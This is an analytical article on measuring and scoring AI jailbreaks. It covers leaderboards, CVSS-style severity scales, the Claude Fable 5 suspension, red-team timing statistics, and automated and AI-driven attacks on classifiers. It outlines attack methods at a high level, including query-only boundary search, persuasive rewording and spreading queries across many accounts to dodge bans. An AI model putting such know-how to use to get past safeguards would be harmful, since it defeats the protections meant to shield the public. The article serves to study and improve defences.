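Critics object that once a test is known, developers can train their models to pass it without making them much safer. A rising score alone doesn't show whether this has happened. In August 2026, F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, gave Grok 4.5 a security score of 45.20, the lowest on its leaderboard. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* gave Grok 4.7 a score of 93.31. The developer may have improved its safeguards in general, or only against the kinds of attack F5 Labs uses.

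FAR.AI defends its test partly on the grounds that it is hard to memorise. FAR.AI can draw new combinations from more than 100 million, has held some attacks back, and plans to revise the standard as attacks change. It also wants developers to learn from the test, since a model that resists all these combinations blocks many of the easiest attacks for a beginner. It sent the developers an unredacted report before publication to help them fix the weaknesses. That was responsible, but it means that passing a later test on the same attacks is weaker evidence of robustness.

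MLCommons relies more on secrecy. Goel and colleagues do not disclose their attacks or the papers those attacks came from, and they plan to use hidden prompts in the full version. In February 2026, MLCommons published a method for choosing and classifying attacks, which calls for attack code that others can check and rerun. Sharing code in this way would make the results easier to trust, but MLCommons would have more trouble keeping the attacks secret.

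Revising a test makes it harder to train for, but it also makes new results hard to compare with earlier ones. Between two monthly editions of its leaderboard, F5 Labs lowered the score of GPT-5.4 Nano from 91.49 to 74.73. Readers need to know whether the model or the test changed. The evaluator can make the results comparable by running the new test on old models too, as long as the developer still offers them.

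Even an unfamiliar test sets only a minimum standard. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from before the newest models came out, Davies reports that his team had jailbroken every frontier model it tested.

A failure on FAR.AI's test is much stronger evidence than a pass, because rival models resisted the same attacks, which shows that better safeguards were possible. The ranking is less certain in the middle. F5 Labs also puts Claude Fable 5 near the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, but it gave GPT-5.5 only 65.35, while Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for that model. FAR.AI's test would need a stronger attacker to separate the two best models, which both scored zero.

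Timm and colleagues also did not directly check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker, so a detailed but wrong set of instructions could count as a success.

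## The view that an attack should be rated by the harm it enables

Supporters of severity scoring start with capability gain, or uplift, which is what a successful attack gives the attacker beyond the tools already available. A jailbreak that produces wrong instructions gives no uplift, and one that produces correct instructions gives little if the same text is in any library. Supporters also count effort, because a harmful attack is worse if anyone can repeat it than if only a few people can. But a developer can safely ignore an attack that gains the attacker nothing, even if it takes only five minutes.

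Certifiers score a product by the easiest known attack on it. Severity scorers rate each attack separately, so two attacks on the same model may get very different scores. Severity scores help a developer who has received a jailbreak report decide whether and how soon to fix it. They are less useful to a buyer, because a model may have no severity scores only because nobody has tried to attack it, whereas a certifier has to search for attacks before passing a product.

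### How security teams score software flaws

Security teams have ranked software flaws by severity since 2005, when the first version of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) appeared. CVSS gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. A large company may learn of hundreds of flaws in a month and cannot fix them all at once, so the scores help it decide what to fix first.

Version 3.1, from 2019, combines harm and effort in a simple way. The scorer calculates an impact value $I$ from how far the flaw lets an attacker read data, change it or make the system unavailable. The scorer also calculates an exploitability value $E$, which is higher if the attacker can work over the internet, needs no account and does not have to trick a user into helping. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the score is

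$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } I = 0,\\ \min(I + E,\ 10) & \text{if } I > 0,\end{cases}$$

rounded up to one decimal place. $I$ can reach 5.9 and $E$ can reach 3.9.

| Who can exploit the flaw | What they gain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| anyone on the internet | full control | 9.8 |
| someone with physical access to the machine | full control | 6.8 |
| anyone on the internet | a little private information | 5.3 |
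| anyone on the internet | nothing | 0 |

Harm is the larger term in the formula, and effort doesn't count if there is no harm. Version 4.0, published in 2023, replaced the formula with a lookup table based on experts' rankings, but scores still depend on both harm and effort.

According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic explicitly modelled its jailbreak scale on CVSS. Anthropic proposed the scale after the US government forced one of the company's models offline over a jailbreak whose severity nobody could agree on.

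### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the episode. On 9 June 2026, the company released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

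On 12 June, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

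The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. According to this commentary, officials had heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. CNAS says the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic's account mentions only Amazon's report and no delay by Anthropic.

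The administration stressed the jailbreak's source, a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said that only "verbal evidence" supported it. CNAS considered its severity still contested.

Anthropic then reviewed the report and the evidence with the government and Amazon. It says several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. In its view, Amazon's researchers had only reached the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

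Anthropic still trained a new classifier against the technique. It reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that the negotiations had made "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

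Press accounts match Anthropic's on the dates, the shutdown and the outline of what Amazon found. The results for the weaker models and the 99% figure come only from Anthropic. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, again only according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick's quoted words are about the negotiations and don't show whether his department came to accept that the jailbreak was minor.

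### What the weaker models could show

Outsiders got past the safeguards of a new model within three days, which would have alarmed an evaluator who rates systems by the effort needed to break them. But an evaluator who rates attacks by harm, and who accepts Anthropic's tests, would have found the episode trivial, because an attacker could have obtained the same flaws and code from a model already on the market.

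The tests have a limit that mirrors the one on effort. Let $Y$ be everything a jailbreak could get out of a model, let $O$ be the outputs that somebody has actually obtained with it, and let $g(y)$ be the capability gain from output $y$. Since $O$ is a part of $Y$,

$$\max_{y \in O} g(y) \;\le\; \max_{y \in Y} g(y).$$

The gain measured so far is a lower bound on what attackers could get from the model, and further testing can only raise it while the available tools stay the same. The best known attack gives an upper bound on the effort they need. Errors in either estimate make a system look safer than it is, since real attackers may get more out of the model than the testers did, and with less effort.

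Anthropic showed that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, but not that the technique would fail to uncover harder ones in other software. Testers could check this by using the technique on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 is known to find, but Anthropic doesn't report such a test. It also doesn't say what prompts the weaker models received or how many tries they had. A model given the right file and a hint about where to look has an easier task than one searching a whole program.

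If Anthropic's results are right, the new classifier did little to reduce what attackers could get. When it blocks a request, the user is told and the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the same flaws, though Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and might refuse some of these requests. Anthropic made Fable 5 less convenient for ordinary programmers to stop a jailbreak that it considered minor. This makes more sense as a concession to get the controls lifted than as a response to the harm.

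A severity scale also wouldn't have helped the government decide what to do before the jailbreak was rated. Anyone can see at once that a jailbreak works, but measuring its capability gain means testing other models, which takes time. Officials who suspect that a model can help people break into power grids could reasonably treat an unexamined jailbreak as severe for a few days. It took 18 days to lift the controls, and a procedure agreed in advance might have shortened that.

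### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). The scorer gives points on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What gives a low score or zero |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | the output is as good as a domain expert's work, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences | existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same |
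| Breadth of capability gain | the technique works for many targets, tasks or types of attack | it works on only a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | the jailbreak works on the first or second try and the user needs little skill with language models | it takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | the technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

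The score counts two kinds of skill separately. Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the output replaces, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. Suppose anyone can paste in a jailbreak that makes a model list 500 suspected flaws, of which five are real. The jailbreak is easy to use, but its capability gain is low because only an expert could pick out the five. The score therefore takes into account whether the jailbroken answers are any good, which FAR.AI's leaderboard did not check.

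Ease of weaponization roughly corresponds to exploitation in the smartcard table, and discoverability to identification, except that here an easier attack gets more points rather than fewer.

The scorer adds the points to get a provisional level. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0, regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, the scorer can raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: a single output that is dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; a weakness that will take a long time to fix; and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others.

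Certifiers have no theory to justify adding their points, but there is a plausible one here. If a jailbreak's harm $H$ is roughly proportional to its gain $G$, its breadth $B$, how easily people can use it $W$ and how many can obtain it $D$, then

$$H = G \times B \times W \times D, \qquad \log H = \log G + \log B + \log W + \log D.$$

Adding points would then amount to multiplying the underlying quantities, as long as each point stands for the same multiple. Anthropic doesn't make this argument, but it calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit" and intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Zero gain needs its own rule because, under the formula, there is no harm if $G$ is zero, however many points the attack scores on the other axes. The assumption of equal multiples is the weak part of the argument, because nobody has measured whether a step from 1 to 2 in capability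 gain matters as much as a step from 3 to 4.

The rule against lowering the level prevents a developer from arguing for a lower rating after a jailbreak scores high. It doesn't restrict how the developer assigns the points, which involves most of the judgement. A developer who wanted a low rating would only need to find that the jailbreak gave no capability gain.

Discoverability is also awkward to score. If Amazon's researchers told only Anthropic and the government about their technique, it would score zero on this axis. The score would rise if they published it, so severity depends partly on whom the finder tells. This is partly justified, because attackers can't copy a technique they have never seen. But they can discover it themselves, and Amazon's researchers had needed three days at most. If CNAS is right that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5, keeping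 one technique confidential would have been poor protection.

CNAS proposes a similar set of four axes for the US government. Three of them, universality, unlocks and diffusion, largely overlap with Anthropic's axes. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. The UK AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend the jailbreak to longer tasks. Anthropic's scale doesn't mention depth, but it could be counted under breadth or ease of weaponization.

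Both proposals contain less about what the model is connected to. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's view that severity should depend on consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access or set off an automated action, and not on the technique alone. The same jailbreak could produce an offensive paragraph in a simple chatbot and lead to data theft in a company's AI agent with access to customer records. The model's developer can't know about every such agent, so a company that builds one would have to adjust the score for its own system, as CVSS allows.

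### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of programs use to keep logs. Attackers could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text.

Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021 and again today. In 2021, the jailbreak would have been severe, assuming no other tool or model could find the flaw. Today it would be rated CJS-0, because Log4Shell is widely known and scanners detect it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the baseline, meaning what attackers can do without the model, has changed.

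CVSS measures how dangerous a flaw is to whoever has it, while the CJS scale measures how much the model helped someone find it. A jailbreak's CJS rating can therefore go out of date even if neither the jailbreak nor the model has changed. Log4Shell's CVSS rating of 10.0, the maximum, still applies because a server running the vulnerable version of Log4j is as easy to take over as it was in 2021.

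The baseline also affects what Fable 5 will do without a jailbreak. Its classifiers are meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and to be more lenient about easier flaws. Anthropic reasons that defenders benefit from finding and fixing these easier flaws, while attackers who could find them anyway gain little. As other models improve, Anthropic can treat more of the blocked requests leniently.

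Rating each jailbreak by the harm it adds can miss harm that several companies enable together. Suppose three companies release equally capable models, and an attacker can jailbreak any of them to find the same 50 flaws, which no other tool can find. Each company can truthfully say that its own jailbreak adds nothing, because the attacker could have used either of the other two models. All three jailbreaks therefore score zero, even though the attacker can find 50 flaws. The companies could prevent this only if all three fixed their models.

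A developer's own releases also raise the baseline. Five of the eight models that Anthropic used for comparison in the Fable 5 case were its own. If each new model finds 10% more flaws than the last, and attackers jailbreak every model, no single jailbreak increases the number of flaws they can find by more than 10%. After ten releases, however, they can find about 2.6 times as many flaws as at the start.

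A government that wants to know how much AI has helped attackers overall needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023. Developers deciding what to fix need the moving baseline, because fixing a jailbreak does no good if attackers can switch to another model. CNAS wants the government to test the same jailbreak on every developer's models, which would address the three companies' problem because officials could then ask all three to fix it.

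### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which has four components. Kumari describes capability gain as what the jailbreak unlocks, and capability scope as how broad or powerful the unlocked ability is. Ease of deployment is how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice, and ease of discovery is how easily others can find and reproduce it. The Forum plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December 2026.

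In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) reports that each component gets a score from 0 to 3 and that capability gain governs the rating. If the scores were simply added, a harmless trick could rank above a dangerous jailbreak. For example, a well-known trick might work on every kind of request and be usable by anyone, but produce only what a free scanner would. It would score 0 for gain and 3 for each of the other three components, a total of 9. Another jailbreak might let experts do something entirely new but be narrower and harder to find and use. It could score 3 for gain but 2, 1 and 1 for the others, a total of 7.

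A common scale could also make information-sharing between AI companies more useful. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, the Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses, which may include jailbreaks. A company that receives a warning from a rival needs to know how urgent it is, and it can act faster on a score from a shared scale than on a description in the rival's own terms.

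### A score without capability gain

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI models, had already built a scale of its own, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF). 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* also names CVSS as the inspiration. The formula is

$$\text{JEF} = 10 \times (0.25\,V + 0.15\,M + 0.3\,R + 0.3\,F),$$

where $V$ is the share of vendors whose models the jailbreak works on, $M$ the share of models, $R$ the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and $F$ the average fidelity of the answers, which reflects how well they deliver what the attacker asked for. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* works through an example. A jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and has a fidelity of 80% scores 6.95.

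| What the scale considers | CJS draft | Jailbreak Rating Framework | JEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | yes | yes | no |
| Range of tasks or subjects | yes | yes | yes, 30% of the score |
| How easy the jailbreak is to use | yes | yes | no |
| How easy it is to find or obtain | yes | yes | no |
| Number of vendors and models affected | no | no | yes, 40% of the score |
| Quality of the answers | as part of capability gain | not listed separately | yes, 30% of the score |

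JEF can rank jailbreaks in the opposite order from the other two scales. Suppose a jailbreak works only on the most capable model in 0DIN's example, which is one of 5 vendors and one of 10 models. Even if it adapts to every subject and the answers are perfect, it scores

$$10 \times (0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.15 \times 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 6.65,$$

less than the 6.95 in 0DIN's example. On the CJS scale, this jailbreak might be critical, because no other model can do what it unlocks. JEF would give a perfect 10 to a jailbreak that made every model recite a fact from an encyclopedia, provided that it worked equally well on the other subjects.

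JEF has advantages. A jailbreak that works on many vendors' models probably exploits a weakness they share, which no single company can fix for the rest. Most of the inputs are simple counts, so two scorers are likely to agree, whereas they could easily disagree about whether an answer "significantly accelerates" an expert. 0DIN uses the score to sort the hundreds of reports it receives each month, where quick, consistent scoring may matter more than a precise estimate of harm.

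### Who does the scoring

A company that finds a severe jailbreak in its own model may have to withdraw the model, warn the government and explain itself to customers, so it has an incentive to judge the jailbreak minor. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic judged Amazon's jailbreak minor on the basis of its own tests, after two and a half weeks without public access to the model. In the same announcement, it proposed a severity scale that listed capability gain first. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak provided little capability gain.

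That doesn't make the scale wrong, because an attack that gives attackers nothing new is less serious than one that does, no matter who says so. An outsider with Amazon's report could also repeat the comparison by giving the same code to Kimi K2.7 or GPT-5.5, which would be much easier than checking a claim about how long novices persist. But there are good reasons not to publish a report that describes a working jailbreak.

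The Forum's framework spreads the judgement across several companies, but this does not make it independent. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, described the Forum to a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026 as an industry-supported non-profit, and all six of its members at the time were AI developers. The members compete with one another and might challenge a rival's lenient score, as Amazon in effect did when it reported the Fable 5 jailbreak. But they all benefit from a scale that rates few jailbreaks as severe. xAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's test, was not among the six.

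Smartcard certification divides the work better, because the developer does not have the final say. CNAS recommends a similar arrangement for jailbreaks, in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce the attack, test it on other developers' models and assess its severity. Officials would then choose a response to match the severity, from a simple fix to restricting access by verified identity or cutting off public access. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing, but it has not offered to let anyone else decide the score.

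Government scorers would have biases too, because an official will be blamed for underrating a jailbreak that later causes a disaster, while overrating one mostly causes trouble for a company and its users. Publishing the points for each axis, but not the technique, would let outsiders see whether the disagreement was about the capability gain or how widely the jailbreak might spread. In June 2026, the public had only the words "narrow" and "highly credible" to judge by.

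### Harms other than cyberattacks

Anthropic's scale and the Forum's framework cover only cyberattacks, where capability gain is relatively easy to test. A scorer can run the exploit code on a test machine to see whether it works, then ask a weaker model for the same code. Testing instructions for a biological weapon this way would require someone to carry out the dangerous laboratory work, so scorers in biology would have to rely much more on expert opinion or safer substitute experiments.

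The moving baseline would also mean something different for jailbreaks than it does for software flaws. Log4Shell is less dangerous today partly because owners of affected systems have had years to install the corrected version. Once scanners can detect a flaw, defenders can use them too, so a fall in capability gain often comes with a fall in the danger itself. Instructions for making a pathogen don't become less dangerous once everyone can read them. A jailbreak that yielded them would correctly score zero for capability gain because it would add nothing to what attackers already had, but an official would be wrong to take that score as a sign that the threat had passed.

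0DIN's scale has a wider scope. *JEF Framework Expansion* announces seven new scoring attributes for kinds of harm that the framework didn't cover, including chemical and biological ones. The formula is easy to extend because it doesn't account for what attackers could do without the model. For chemical and biological weapons, that is the hardest question to answer and the most important one for deciding how strong the safeguards need to be.

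## Whether red-team effort predicts what real attackers need

Certifiers and developers who write safety cases need to know how much effort an attack would take in the real world. Real attackers work in private, so evaluators time a red team instead and assume that attackers would need a roughly proportional amount of effort. If that assumption is wrong, a jailbreak that took a red team seven hours might take a criminal a few minutes or several months.

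### Timings from the UK AI Security Institute

The best-known timings come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models up to October 2025. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert tested each for a universal jailbreak that would produce answers about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first system, because an already public attack worked on it, and more than seven hours on the second, where the expert had to develop a new attack. UK AISI puts the increase at about 40-fold.

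The testers attack models professionally and often work with the developers. They have broken every system they tested, so each figure is the time they took to break a system.

Davies, a UK AISI researcher, gives more figures in his talk, though he calls time a "pretty rough metric". One model took his team about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms, a 30-fold difference that arose because its developer had concentrated on a narrow set of biological requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

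According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, UK AISI needed six hours of expert work in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied, including in longer, multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated the safeguards before release, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version. UK AISI could not check the final safeguards because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

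| System | Type of harm | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems | biological | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two | biological | over 7 hours |
| One model in Davies's talk | biological | about 5 hours |
| The same model | other harms | about 10 minutes |
| A recent model with weaker safeguards | biological | about 30 minutes |
| A recent model with stronger safeguards | biological | about 5 hours |
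| GPT-5.5 before its final update | cyberattacks | 6 hours |

That makes seven timings, some of which may come from the same test. Less exact timings reported in 2026 are similar. For example, UK AISI needed hours to days for Claude Fable 5. Penligent, a security company, reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6, some within hours.

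These figures can't predict the time for the next model. In data from a public attack competition, UK AISI found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The developer's investment in safeguards, which can differ between products, mattered much more.

### How much a single timing can show

Luck also affects how long a search takes. If an expert has a constant chance per hour of finding a jailbreak, a single search that took seven hours is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true average of about 2 to 280 hours.

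The 40-fold rise is just as uncertain. If two systems are equally hard to break, the ratio of one search time to the other falls below $x$ with probability $x/(1+x)$, which reaches 97.5% at $x = 39$. The 95% interval for the true ratio therefore runs from a 39th of the observed ratio to 39 times it:

$$\frac{40}{39} \approx 1 \quad\text{to}\quad 40 \times 39 \approx 1{,}600.$$

How each system was broken is better evidence of progress than the ratio. A public attack was enough to break the first, while an expert had to invent a new attack to break the second. That is an improvement whether it multiplied the attacker's work by 5 or by 500. To narrow that range, UK AISI would have to give each model to several experts working separately.

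### Anthropic's contest

A contest can collect far more hours. In 2025, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break a version of its Constitutional Classifiers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats in seven days. Four of them extracted harmful answers to the eight target questions, but only one did so with a fully universal jailbreak.

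OpenAI's testing of GPT-5 was of similar size. According to the trade publication SC Media, an OpenAI spokesperson said internal and external red-teaming took about 5,000 hours. At least three groups of researchers still claimed to have jailbroken the model, which came out in August 2025. They may have counted successes that fell short of a universal jailbreak. Either way, the 5,000 hours are hard to interpret without knowing how many jailbreaks the red teams found.

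### From test hours to public hours

Suppose that a red team works for $T$ hours and has a constant chance $\lambda$ per hour of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that it finds none is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To get the 95% upper limit on the rate, an evaluator looks for the value of $\lambda$ that would leave only a 5% chance of finding none:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

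If nobody had succeeded in Anthropic's contest, the limit would have been 3/3,700, or one jailbreak per 1,235 hours. Because one person did succeed, the evaluator has to use the chance of finding at most one:

$$e^{-\lambda T}(1 + \lambda T) = 0.05, \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{4.74}{T}.$$

This gives an upper limit of one jailbreak per 780 hours, while the best single estimate is one per 3,700.

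Suppose the public spends 370,000 hours on the same system, a hundred times as long as the 3,700-hour test. That would take 10,000 people working 37 hours each. The table shows how many successes to expect, depending on what the test found. The last row counts all four people who got answers to the target questions.

| Successes in 3,700 hours | Upper limit on the rate | Best estimate for the public | Upper limit for the public |
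|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one per 1,235 hours | none available | 300 |
| 1 | one per 780 hours | 100 | 474 |
| 4 | one per 404 hours | 400 | 915 |

If the public's effort were spread over seven days, as the contest was, the best estimate is that the public would find a universal jailbreak about every 100 minutes. The contest is also consistent with a much lower rate, but even at the 95% lower limit the public would find about five in that time, with a less than 1% chance of finding none.

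The 300 in the first row doesn't depend on the length of the test. If the red team finds nothing in $T$ hours and the public spends $100T$ hours, the upper limit is $3/T \times 100T = 300$ for any $T$. A developer can reduce this number only by making its own testing a larger share of all the effort people will ever spend on the model.

These are counts of successes, and many people would find the same jailbreak. The calculation also doesn't account for the developer fixing some weaknesses during that time.

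### Why one hour is not like another

The calculation assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a jailbreak, regardless of who is working. The contestants found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, while UK AISI's experts needed five to seven hours on well-defended systems. At the experts' pace, the contestants would have found more than 500, though the comparison is rough because the targets were different.

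Suppose that one person in 1,000 can find a universal jailbreak, in 10 hours on average, and that nobody else ever can. If 200 people each work 18.5 hours in a contest, they work 3,700 hours in total. About 84% of such contests would produce no jailbreak, mostly because no capable person had entered. From that result, the developer would calculate an upper limit of one jailbreak per 1,235 hours.

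That limit is correct for the average hour of effort, since the whole population averages one success per 10,000 hours. But it is badly wrong for capable attackers, who need only 10 hours. If 20,000 members of the public started at once, about 20 of them would be capable, and the first success would come after half an hour on average. That person could publish the jailbreak for the other 19,999 to use. How soon the public can use a jailbreak therefore depends on its best attackers, whose speed is hard to estimate from a red team's average.

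Attackers also learn, so a tester who has failed for 20 hours knows more about the safeguards than one who has just started. If the chance of success grows in proportion to the hours already worked, a team that found nothing in $T$ hours could expect up to nine successes in the next $T$ hours, compared with up to three at a constant rate. Davies says that his team responds with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so a time it recorded last year may overstate what the same people would need today.

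Other differences make real attackers slower than a red team. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Developers may ban a real attacker's accounts, so the safety-case model adds hours for bans. A successful jailbreak may also produce an answer that is wrong or that a novice can't follow, which UK AISI's timings don't account for.

The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is a reasonable minimum for a novice who works alone, but it doesn't predict how long a novice who can copy someone else's jailbreak will need. Evaluators can still use expert times to rank systems if the same team attacks each one for the same type of harm.

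### Automated search

In February 2026, UK AISI announced that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks for two of the best-defended systems in use. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the search took about 660,000 queries and $330 against the Constitutional Classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against the classifier screening requests to GPT-5. The search had only query access, and each query revealed only whether the system had blocked it.

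UK AISI scored the answers by checking them for specific technical details. On harmful questions that the search had not used, Sonnet 4.5's average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic prompting. GPT-5's average was 75.6%. According to Davies and colleagues, Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. A program therefore did for $330 what one contestant had managed during the contestants' combined 3,700 hours of work, though the program attacked a later version of the classifiers.

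The $330 covers only the queries. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the search, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. The search attacked only the classifiers, so Davies and colleagues also used a simple jailbreak, found by people, to get past the model's own refusals.

The accounts were also exempt from bans. If a developer blocked half of the 660,000 queries and banned each account after 100 blocked ones, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. At $5 each, they would cost $16,500, 50 times as much as the queries, and someone would have to open them all without being noticed. Davies and colleagues recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns across many queries, because a safeguard that judges each exchange separately is hard to defend against this kind of search.

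The work and money an attack takes therefore depend on what the attacker starts with. Inventing the search took months of skilled work, running it on a new system takes a few hundred dollars if nobody bans the accounts, and copying a finished jailbreak takes almost nothing. Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who might struggle to build the search themselves. UK AISI withheld the code, the attack texts and some details for that reason. If someone else released a working program, these attackers would no longer need the skill to build one.

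The search also shows how a failed test can mislead. UK AISI found that random search, an older method, failed completely even against a basic classifier. If an evaluator had made 660,000 random attempts on the Constitutional Classifiers and all had failed, the same formula would have given an upper limit of one success per 220,000 queries. That limit would have been true of random search, but it would not have shown that a better method could succeed for $330.

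Developers can also automate their own red-teaming. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years, searching for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, some 3,000 times the price of UK AISI's queries.

OpenAI says it used the universal jailbreaks from this testing to improve the safeguards. If Penligent's account is right, UK AISI still found others before the release. A very large search using one set of methods may therefore miss weaknesses that people using different methods can find in hours.

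In the same announcement, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates can't be converted into hours of attacker effort, because an attacker who can tell which attacks are among the 8.5% that work would use those.

### AI models as attackers

An AI model can also replace the human red-teamer. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used downloadable models without refusal training to attack three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests, with no human expert. An attack succeeded only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

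| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that rewrites the request after each refusal | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play | 0.2% | 0.04% | not tested |

These successes are on single requests, so they are easier to achieve than universal jailbreaks. The fixed disguises failed in almost all of about 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Nasr and colleagues' warning about testing only with old attacks therefore applies here too.

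Against the two Fable models, the search made about half of its successes at the first of its three steps. An attacker who keeps using the same program would therefore gain less over time than a constant success rate implies, until somebody improves the program. A human attacker who improves with practice would show the opposite pattern.

Franco's figures also show why an evaluator should check how an attack failed. Fable 5 replied to 56% of the attacks in the first two rows, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When the models replied, the search succeeded about equally often, 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Much of Fable 5's advantage against the search therefore came from replying less often.

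Attackers can download better models every few months, so it would be useful to know how much a more capable attacker model raises the success rate. Franco's study can't isolate this effect. It used one version of Qwen to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer version to attack Fable 5.1 some months later. Fable 5.1's worse results could come from weaker safeguards, a better attacker, or both.

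Franco thinks a better attacker can't explain all of the change, because it should have raised every success rate by a similar factor. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate for persuasion rose 18-fold, while the rate for the search less than doubled. On requests about child safety, the search's success rate fell by almost half, which is good evidence that the safeguards changed, since a better attacker shouldn't succeed less often. The large rise for persuasion is weaker evidence. Persuasion rewords each request only once, so its success may depend more on how well the attacker writes than the success of a search, which can revise failed attempts. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this.

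### Hours, queries or money

The contest and UK AISI's search each produced a universal jailbreak for a version of the same defence, so their units of effort can be roughly compared. The contest's cost in the table assumes a wage of $50 an hour.

| Unit | Anthropic's contest | UK AISI's search |
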